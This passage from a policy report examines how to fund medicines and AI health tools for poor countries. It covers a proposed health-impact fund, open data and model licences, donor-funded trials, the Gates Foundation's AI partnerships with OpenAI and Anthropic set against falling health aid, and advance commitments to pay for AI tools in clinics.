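| Malaria drug | 4 million | – | $240 million |

The river fever cure would need to reach only 200,000 patients a year to prevent two million DALYs. Selling it to those patients at $40 each would have brought in $8 million. Under the fund, the company's reward therefore does not depend on patients' incomes. The company also has a reason to get the medicine used, since it earns nothing from unused doses.

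The main objection is that nobody can measure the health gain well enough. Assessors would have to estimate what would have happened to patients without the medicine, and separate the medicine's effect from that of the nurse who made the diagnosis. Records are worst where the poorest patients live. Within a few years, researchers more than halved even their forecast of the deaths that pneumococcal vaccines would prevent.

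Because the pool is fixed, an error in assessing one medicine changes every company's payment. If assessors credit the asthma inhaler with 4.5 million DALYs instead of three million, its payment rises from $300 million to $360 million, and the river fever cure loses $40 million. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby the assessors. Their income would also be hard to forecast, because it would depend on which other medicines joined.

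Supporters reply that ordinary sales are a much worse measure of health, since treating a rich patient's baldness brings in more money than treating a poor patient's malaria. An error that inflates every estimate by the same percentage would also leave all the payments unchanged. This is a good reply to the complaint that measurement would be rough, but the measurements could still be biased, since assessors would probably find it easier to document the benefits of medicines used in well-run hospitals.

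Nobody has tested the fund at scale. Pogge and Hollis suggested starting with $6 billion a year, well above what all funders together spent on neglected-disease research in 2023. Governments have not provided the money, although they could recover some of it through lower medicine prices at home.

AI might make the assessments cheaper by analysing clinic records and surveys, but the Nigerian experiment with community health workers showed that better notes do not always mean better care. If AI also led companies to invent many more medicines, a fixed pool would pay less for each DALY. Lower payments would be sensible for medicines that had become cheap to invent, but they could discourage companies from developing those that still needed expensive trials.

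### Open data, computing and licences

Governments and charities can also fund resources that any researcher may use. This kind of push funding suits AI particularly well because a dataset or model costs almost nothing to share once it exists. Before the current wave of AI, Medicines for Malaria Venture took a similar approach with physical samples, sending researchers free boxes of 400 compounds that act against various germs and parasites. It expected them to publish their findings within two years.

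Several recent programmes aim to produce data for AI. In June 2025 the British government put £8 million into OpenBind, which uses automated chemistry and a powerful X-ray facility near Oxford to record how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. It plans to publish 500,000 such measurements over five years. The same year, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation offered $50 million to teams that would share data while looking for antibiotics against a group of especially hard-to-kill bacteria.

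These sums are small by the standards of drug development. MSF (2025) reported that a single trial of treatments for drug-resistant tuberculosis had cost it €33.9 million, several times the government's contribution to OpenBind. But general data help researchers on every disease, including diseases whose laboratories are much better funded. In the earlier model of research spending, such data raise productivity for all diseases and leave the ratio between diseases of rich and poor populations unchanged. To change the ratio, funders have to choose what to measure with neglected diseases in mind, for instance by giving priority to proteins from the parasites that cause Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

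Computing power need not be a major obstacle to this work. Boltz-2, a free model released in 2025, takes about 20 seconds on one specialised chip to predict how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein. Checking 100,000 molecules would take about 560 hours and cost roughly $1,400 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. Training a large new model costs far more, and few African universities could afford it. In March 2025, Cassava Technologies, an African company, announced plans for data centres with advanced AI chips in South Africa and four other countries, but researchers would still need a budget to rent the chips.

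Licences may matter more. Google DeepMind lets academics use AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial work only, whereas both academics and companies may use Boltz-2. Nonprofits that develop drugs for neglected diseases depend on companies such as Sanofi to make and register those drugs, so a non-commercial licence may hinder their work. A public funder could therefore require that the models it pays for be open to everyone, including companies working on neglected diseases.

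Funders can also attach conditions to the medicines their grants produce. DNDi noted in 2019 that a growing number of public and charitable funders were adding grant clauses on fair and affordable access. The WHO's pandemic agreement, adopted in May 2025, commits its members to develop policies of this kind, but only for pandemic products. Strict conditions can drive companies away from a profitable drug. The risk is smaller for neglected diseases because, according to DNDi, companies consider a compound's economic value for such a disease "very limited or null" unless it could earn a voucher.

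### Should donors pay for trials?

If AI produces far more good drug candidates than anyone can afford to test, choosing between push and pull funding largely means deciding how to fund trials. Suppose a drug's trials cost $50 million and one drug in four succeeds. A donor that pays for the trials spends an average of $200 million per success.

If a company pays for its projects itself, waits six years for its reward and has investors who want 10% a year, it needs a reward of $354 million for each success. A donor that could earn 3% a year in the meantime would have to set aside about $297 million today to pay that reward. Pull funding would then be the better choice only if companies picked or ran projects well enough for at least 37% to succeed, instead of 25%.

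Companies may be better than donors at choosing which drug projects to fund, since they know the weaknesses of their own molecules and lose their own money when they are wrong. Officials may also be slow to abandon a project they have announced. The companies' advantage is greatest when nobody knows where the next good idea will come from, which is why pull funding makes sense for discovery. AI has made discovery cheaper, and open models let donors examine candidates almost as easily as companies can. But AI has not yet become much better at predicting which drugs will work in patients, so donors would still back many failures.

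Trials also need equipped clinics and trained staff, as well as money. Many of the clinics that tested fexinidazole had never taken part in a trial. DNDi and its partners renovated nine rural hospitals, installed solar panels, generators and internet connections, and trained more than 200 people. A company competing for a reward has little reason to build facilities that its rivals could use later.

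Trial patients can be scarce too. The main trial of fexinidazole for sleeping sickness enrolled 394 people, and all of Africa now reports fewer than 700 cases of the disease a year. If a large prize persuaded five companies to develop rival drugs, they would compete for the same patients.

A donor can avoid some of this waste by testing several drugs together. Five separate trials, each with 200 patients on a new drug and 200 on the standard treatment, would need 2,000 patients, while one trial in which all five drugs shared a comparison group of 200 would need 1,200. MSF's tuberculosis trial used a design of this kind and helped identify a shorter treatment that patients can take entirely as pills.

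These considerations favor paying for trials, most clearly for diseases with few patients or almost no sales. The case is weaker for tuberculosis or dengue, where companies can expect some revenue and a voucher or purchase commitment might make up the shortfall. Vouchers also have the advantage of not depending on aid budgets, which have been falling.

Paying for trials would not remove the need for a buyer. The malaria vaccine RTS,S received a favourable opinion from European regulators in 2015, but most African countries that use a malaria vaccine introduced one only after Gavi had agreed to help pay. A donor that pays for a trial can at least make the company agree, before the trial begins, to supply the drug at an affordable price. The donor has the most bargaining power at that point because the company has nothing yet to sell.

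## Who is paying to bring AI health tools to poor countries, and is it enough?

Before AI tools can help in poor countries' clinics, somebody has to adapt them to local languages, test them, train staff and pay for their use. The Gates Foundation is the most prominent funder of this work and provides some of the money through partnerships with two leading AI companies.

### Three programmes

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, which aims to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the $50 million commitment as a mix of funding, technology and technical support, but doesn't break it down. The tools are meant to help staff follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. Rwanda will test them first, in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews' *Rwanda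 to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are next, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). No results from the clinics appear to be public yet.

The budget is $50,000 per clinic, and computing should take very little of it. If a clinic has 10,000 visits a year and computing costs four cents per visit, as at Penda Health in Kenya, the yearly computing bill is $400 per clinic, or $400,000 for all 1,000. Clinics will therefore benefit most from money for equipment, training and support staff, so it matters how much of the $50 million is cash.

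The foundation and Anthropic announced a larger partnership in May 2026, worth $200 million over four years. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that Anthropic's half is credits for its AI model, Claude, and help from its technical staff. The foundation's half is grants, programme design and expertise. So at most $100 million, or $25 million a year, is cash, and it is divided among health, education, farming and job training.

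Anthropic says health in low- and middle-income countries will get the largest part. Some of the work will help governments decide where to send staff and supplies, and make malaria and tuberculosis forecasts easier for non-specialists to use. Researchers will also use Claude to look for vaccines and drugs, starting with polio, HPV and preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder. HPV causes roughly 350,000 deaths a year, 90% of them in low- and middle-income countries. A new treatment could help women who already have the infection, but many girls still lack the existing vaccine.

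Anthropic describes the partnership as central to its efforts to extend AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not". That is notable coming from a company that sells AI, although free credits can also win future customers. Credits are less flexible than cash, since a clinic can't use them to pay a nurse or repair a solar panel. They also probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because Claude's normal price has to cover more than computing.

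The foundation's September 2026 pledge of at least $1 billion over two years is much larger. About 40% will go to health care, 40% to education, 10% to agriculture and 10% to shared resources such as language data, according to allAfrica. That gives health about $400 million, or $200 million a year. The money has to cover drug and vaccine discovery as well as tools for diagnosis, clinical advice and maternity care, so only part of it will reach clinics.

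| Programme | Total | Period | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1000, with OpenAI | $50 million | To 2028 | Funding, technology and technical support, with no breakdown |
| Partnership with Anthropic | $200 million | Four years | Up to $100 million in grants; about $100 million in credits and staff time |
| September 2026 pledge | At least $1 billion | Two years | Foundation funding, about $400 million of it for health |

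These totals may overlap, because the foundation could count its share of the two partnerships toward its pledge.

*Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute* (Rinaldi, 2026) repeats the foundation's claim that one tool raised diagnostic accuracy in Kenyan clinics by 16%. The claim appears to describe the first Penda study, in which diagnostic errors fell by about 16%, but accuracy rose from 65% to 71%, a relative gain of only 9%. The later randomised trial did not show that patients recovered better with the tool.

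Bishop reports that Suzman expects the $1 billion to grow. Suzman also admits that it is a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on commercial products, according to *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026).

### The gap left by aid cuts

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute, estimates that health aid from all donors fell by 12% in 2025 and by another 5% in 2026, a total fall of about 16% (Think Global Health, *The State of Global Health Funding*, 2026).

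OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) covers only bilateral aid, which rich governments give directly rather than through the core budgets of international organisations. It projects a steeper fall of 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, or $5 billion to $8 billion. The table compares several recent changes in health funding with the $200 million a year that the foundation has pledged for AI in health. The changes overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice.

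| Change in yearly funding | Amount | AI health pledge as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in bilateral health aid, 2024–26 | $5–8 billion | 2.5–4% |
| Fall in donor governments' HIV funding, 2024–25 | $2.1 billion | 10% |
| Fall in Britain's health aid, 2025–26 | $891 million | 22% |
| Fall in Gavi's spending, 2025–26 | $447 million | 45% |

Donor government funding for HIV fell 25% in one year, according to KFF's *Donor Government Funding for HIV Drops by $2.1 Billion in 2025* (2026). The OECD projects even steeper cuts in bilateral aid for malaria (60%) and tuberculosis (57%).

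A small AI budget could replace a lot of aid if it made health programmes efficient enough. To do the same work with 29% less money, programmes would have to achieve 41% more with each dollar, and with 46% less money, 85% more. Nothing in the trials so far suggests gains that large, and much health aid pays for medicines, mosquito nets and vaccines, which AI tools in clinics do not make cheaper. This supports Suzman's view that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the cuts.

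Poorer countries have tried to fill the gap themselves. According to Think Global Health, 49 of 54 African countries have raised their health spending. In low-income countries, government health spending per person grew by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, but total spending per person, including aid, still fell by 3% a year.

The United States now requires many countries to contribute more to the programmes it supports, on top of what the Global Fund already asks of them. KFF's *Assessing Co-Financing Requirements in the America First Global Health Strategy MOU Countries* (2026) finds that this significantly increases the burden on their budgets. Their health ministries will have little left to spend on AI tools once a donor's pilot ends.

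Some American aid may return. A bipartisan bill in Congress included $9.4 billion for global health, more than experts had expected, according to Think Global Health's *One year post-USAID, global health funding stuck in limbo*. But the OECD expects total health aid from its members to keep falling after 2026, because several large donors have planned cuts until at least 2028.

A lasting 20% cut in global health funding would lead to 12 million additional child deaths by 2045, and a 30% cut would lead to 16 million, according to IHME's modelling, reported in a Fortune article by Nick Lichtenberg (2025), *Bill Gates decries ‘significant reversal in child deaths’*. Over twenty years, that averages 600,000 or 800,000 additional deaths a year. Funding has fallen by about 16% so far. If that cut lasts and deaths scale in proportion, it would lead to roughly ten million additional child deaths.

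These long-range projections depend on how governments respond, and the Gates Foundation published them while campaigning against the cuts. The reported rise in child deaths in 2025 was also a projection. When IHME made it, the estimated fall in health aid for 2025 was 26.9%. The current estimate is 12%, so the true rise in deaths may have been smaller. Even if the cuts cause only a tenth of the projected deaths, more than a million children will die.

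### Getting tools into clinics

Governments and donors can buy AI health tools as well as fund pilots. Public purchasing has the best record, since it brought tuberculosis screening software to places where patients could not have paid for it. A small country offers a company little revenue, but several can buy together. The Global Drug Facility, a purchasing service for tuberculosis programmes, lists screening software in its catalogue, so a programme can order it without negotiating its own deal.

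Buyers also need systems the tools can work with, such as electronic records. Digital records covered only 12% of Rwanda's hospitals and health centres in 2024, and the country aims for 70% by 2029, according to the Global Fund's *Digitizing Rural Health Facilities in Rwanda*.

Rwanda is still better prepared than most low-income countries, partly because donors have spent so much there. The Global Fund has invested $1.9 billion in the country since 2003, according to its *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study*. That is 38 times the total budget of Horizon 1000. Most of the money went to fighting disease, but some paid for electricity in clinics and for disease databases. Mateen argues in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that the future of African health AI depends as much on such "boring infrastructure" as on bold investment.

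AI companies should find it easier than drug companies to charge poor countries less, because they can prevent resale by tying each account to a verified clinician. OpenAI already offers a version of ChatGPT for clinicians free to verified medical professionals in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026).

OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions using medical research, is also free to American doctors and earns money from advertising. Advertisers will pay much less to reach a doctor in Rwanda, so the company has little commercial reason to adapt the product for poor countries. It has still given the product to a group of Rwandan clinicians who are helping to adapt it, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*.

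Donors can also pay a company to lower its price. In 2012 the Gates Foundation, Unitaid and the US government paid Cepheid $11.1 million to cut the price of its tuberculosis test from $16.86 to $9.98 in 145 countries. Buyers' savings matched that payment after about 1.6 million tests.

Another option is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Google's MedGemma family of medical models, for example, includes one small enough for a good laptop. For a clinic that sees 10,000 patients a year, a $1,500 computer that lasts three years costs five cents per patient, slightly more than the four cents Penda paid for online computing. For a clinic with 2,500 patients a year, it costs 20 cents. Since neither clinic saves money, the main advantages are that the tool works without an internet connection and that no company can withdraw it or raise its price. But a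 small model may give worse advice, and someone has to maintain the computer.

The World Bank promotes "Small AI", its term for cheap tools that work on basic devices with limited connectivity. The World Bank's *Harnessing AI and private innovation to close health gaps* gives the example of portable ultrasound machines in Ethiopia that help rural health workers detect high-risk pregnancies.

Language data may be the best use of donor money, because every developer can use the same recordings. A company has little reason to pay for recordings that its rivals can use, and if it keeps them private, other developers have to repeat the work. The foundation has set aside about $100 million for data in underserved languages, covering education and farming as well as health. It earlier gave $2.2 million to African Next Voices, which recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages. At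 that cost, $100 million would pay for about 45 such projects.

Local testing need not be expensive either. A test on 200 people who have a disease can measure a 90% detection rate to within about four percentage points, close enough to reveal a tool that works badly in that country. The WHO already advises tuberculosis programmes to use local data when they choose the score at which software flags a patient. The World Bank wants governments to set clear standards for testing, safety and accountability. Small countries could share the work by accepting one another's assessments, but each would still need someone to watch for problems after clinics start using a tool.

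Health workers also need training, as Penda's experience with coaching showed. The Global Fund reports that one Rwandan programme trained 10,000 health workers in digital care in 2025. Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, compared with a recommended four, so training takes scarce staff away from patients.

### Buying AI tools in advance

An advance commitment could give companies a reason to adapt and test AI tools before any ministry has agreed to buy them. The main obstacle would be the cost of adaptation and testing, rather than the cost of building a factory, as it was for pneumococcal vaccines. AI companies would still face the same hold-up risk as vaccine makers, because buyers could offer little more than marginal cost once the companies had spent the money.

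Suppose a company spends $5 million adapting a maternity tool to several East African languages and proving that it works. Public clinics would use it for 10 million visits a year, at a computing cost of four cents a visit. If health ministries pay five cents a visit, the company makes $300,000 after computing costs over three years, leaving it $4.7 million short of recovering its investment. A donor could help it break even by promising to add about 16 cents a visit. If only half of such projects succeed, the top-up has to be about 32 cents, because the successful projects must also cover the cost of the failures.

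An independent body has to decide which tools qualify. The WHO already checks vaccines and medicines for United Nations buyers, and national regulators could recognise a similar assessment for AI. The Gates Foundation would be a poor choice of sole judge, since it works closely with two of the companies that might apply. Assessors could first test each tool in local languages, on cases the companies have not seen. The tool could then run silently during real visits, and assessors could compare its advice with the doctor's decisions. Tools that passed would qualify for a small payment, which would rise if a randomised trial showed that patients did better.

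Donors also have to decide what to pay for.

| Payment for | How to measure it | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Each use | The software counts automatically | Running the tool when nobody needs it |
| Each correct diagnosis | Laboratory tests or expert review of a sample | Choosing patients who are easy to diagnose |
| Better health | Large randomised comparisons | Choosing healthier patients or leaving deaths out of the records |

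Paying for each use is cheap to administer but can reward waste. In a 2015 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Jessica Cohen, Pascaline Dupas and Simone Schaner reported a similar problem in an experiment with malaria drugs in Kenya. A very large subsidy got the drugs to many more people, but nearly half of the subsidised pills went to patients who did not have malaria.

Paying for correct diagnoses is closer to what donors want, but expert reviewers can disagree about the same visits, as they did in the Nigerian experiment. Laboratory tests are more reliable for conditions such as malaria and anaemia, but they also cost money. If an audit costs $10 and assessors audit one visit in 100, auditing adds an average of ten cents per visit, more than twice the cost of the computing.

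The goal is better health, but serious harm is so rare in primary care that payments tied to health outcomes would often depend on chance. Suppose a tool cuts the treatment failure rate by a tenth, from the 2% in the Kenyan trial to 1.8%, and assessors compare 5,000 patients who had it with 5,000 who did not. The group with the tool would still have more failures almost a quarter of the time. With 100,000 patients in each group, that would almost never happen. Payment for health outcomes therefore suits a national programme better than a pilot in 50 clinics.

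The best scheme would probably combine a modest payment for each use, deductions when audits find bad advice, and a large bonus when health improves. To make cheating harder, assessors could change the test cases regularly and send actors to clinics posing as patients, as Wagner and colleagues did in India. Donors could also cap the number of visits they pay for, based on the population a clinic serves.

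AI models change every few months, a problem vaccine buyers never had. A commitment should therefore specify how well a tool must perform and let the company choose the model. Each new version would have to pass the test cases before clinics could use it, and the company would have to keep the old version running until then. Major changes might require another silent test. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI medical devices agree with it in advance on which changes they will make and how they will check them.

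Falling costs create a similar problem. The pneumococcal contracts lasted ten years, but if the cost of computing halves every year, a cost of four cents falls to half a cent in three years. Donors should therefore offer shorter contracts with prices that fall over time, and keep some money for better tools that come later. But a company that expects a rival to replace it within a year will want a larger reward before it invests.

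Governments have tried parts of this approach. In 2006 Rwanda began paying some health centres according to the services they provided and the quality of their care. In a 2011 study in *The Lancet*, Paulin Basinga and colleagues compared these centres with others that received the same amount of money without conditions. Births in health facilities rose by 23% and preventive visits by children under two by 56%, but vaccination and the number of women who completed four prenatal visits did not improve. This suggests that such payments can change what clinics do, although not for every service.

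In 2025 the British government announced an advance market commitment of up to £100 million for AI chips from British companies. As in the proposal for health tools, companies get paid only if their products meet agreed standards. But its purpose is to build up a domestic industry, so it will offer little evidence about how to pay for better health.

### Objections to donor-led AI

Critics worry that poor countries will come to depend on a few American companies. By the time a clinic's credits run out, it may have built its records and habits around one company's product. Janet Zhou, a Gates Foundation director, told Reuters that governments may fear "proprietary lock-in" and a loss of sovereignty. She said this was one reason the Anthropic partnership will release language data and other resources for anyone to use.

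Price may be the smaller part of this risk. If a supplier raised its price tenfold, from 4 cents a visit to 40 cents, the 1,000 clinics in Horizon 1000 would owe $4 million a year, which a donor could afford. Replacing a tool that a company had suddenly withdrawn or a government had blocked would be much harder. Public data make it easier for rivals to build an alternative, but that doesn't help a clinic that cannot move its records. Buyers can reduce the risk by insisting that clinics own their data and by testing a second model before they need it.

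Donors' priorities may also displace those of the countries they want to help. Pollard reports that Gates admits to a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry, but says profit does not motivate his views. A ministry that has just lost aid may accept a free AI pilot even if it would rather have more nurses. Suzman replies that 25 years of experience have taught the Gates Foundation to support "governments as they define their own priorities" (*Principles guiding our work with AI*, 2026).

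This reply is convincing in Rwanda, whose government was pursuing AI before Horizon 1000 began. Its health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, calls AI the third major discovery to transform medicine, after vaccines and antibiotics, according to allAfrica. The reply is less convincing in countries without their own AI strategy. A donor could find out what a ministry wants by letting it choose between AI funding and the same amount in cash.

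The most serious objection is that money for AI could save more lives if it were spent on something else. Rinaldi points out that medical drones in Rwanda need clinics to fly to, and aid cuts threaten to close some of those clinics. AI tools also depend on clinics and electricity. Suzman replies that the foundation wants to fund AI in addition to traditional health programmes, not as a replacement for them.

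The foundation's total spending supports his claim so far. IHME estimates that the foundation's contributions to global health rose by 4%, or $249 million, in 2026. These figures imply a total of about $6.5 billion, so the $200 million a year for AI in health is about 3% of it. Which countries receive aid may matter more than how much of it pays for AI. Low-income countries received close to 70% of health aid in the early 2000s but receive less than 40% today, according to the Center for Global Development's *It's Time for Health Aid to Refocus on the Poorest Countries*.

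But even 3% could save many lives in other programmes. The charity evaluator GiveWell has estimated that some of the best charities save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, $200 million would prevent about 40,000 deaths a year. Each clinic in Horizon 1000 would have to prevent about ten deaths with its $50,000 to do as well. If the programme lasts two years and a clinic has 10,000 visits a year, that is about one death prevented for every 2,000 visits, which is a very demanding target for ordinary primary care.

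The target is much easier to meet once the initial work is done. If running a tool and supporting its users then costs 20 cents a visit, the tool has to prevent only one death in 25,000 visits. That is plausible where care is poor, but no trial has shown it. Donors can therefore justify the early spending mainly as a way to find out whether AI tools save lives, provided they pay for large enough trials and stop funding the tools that fail.
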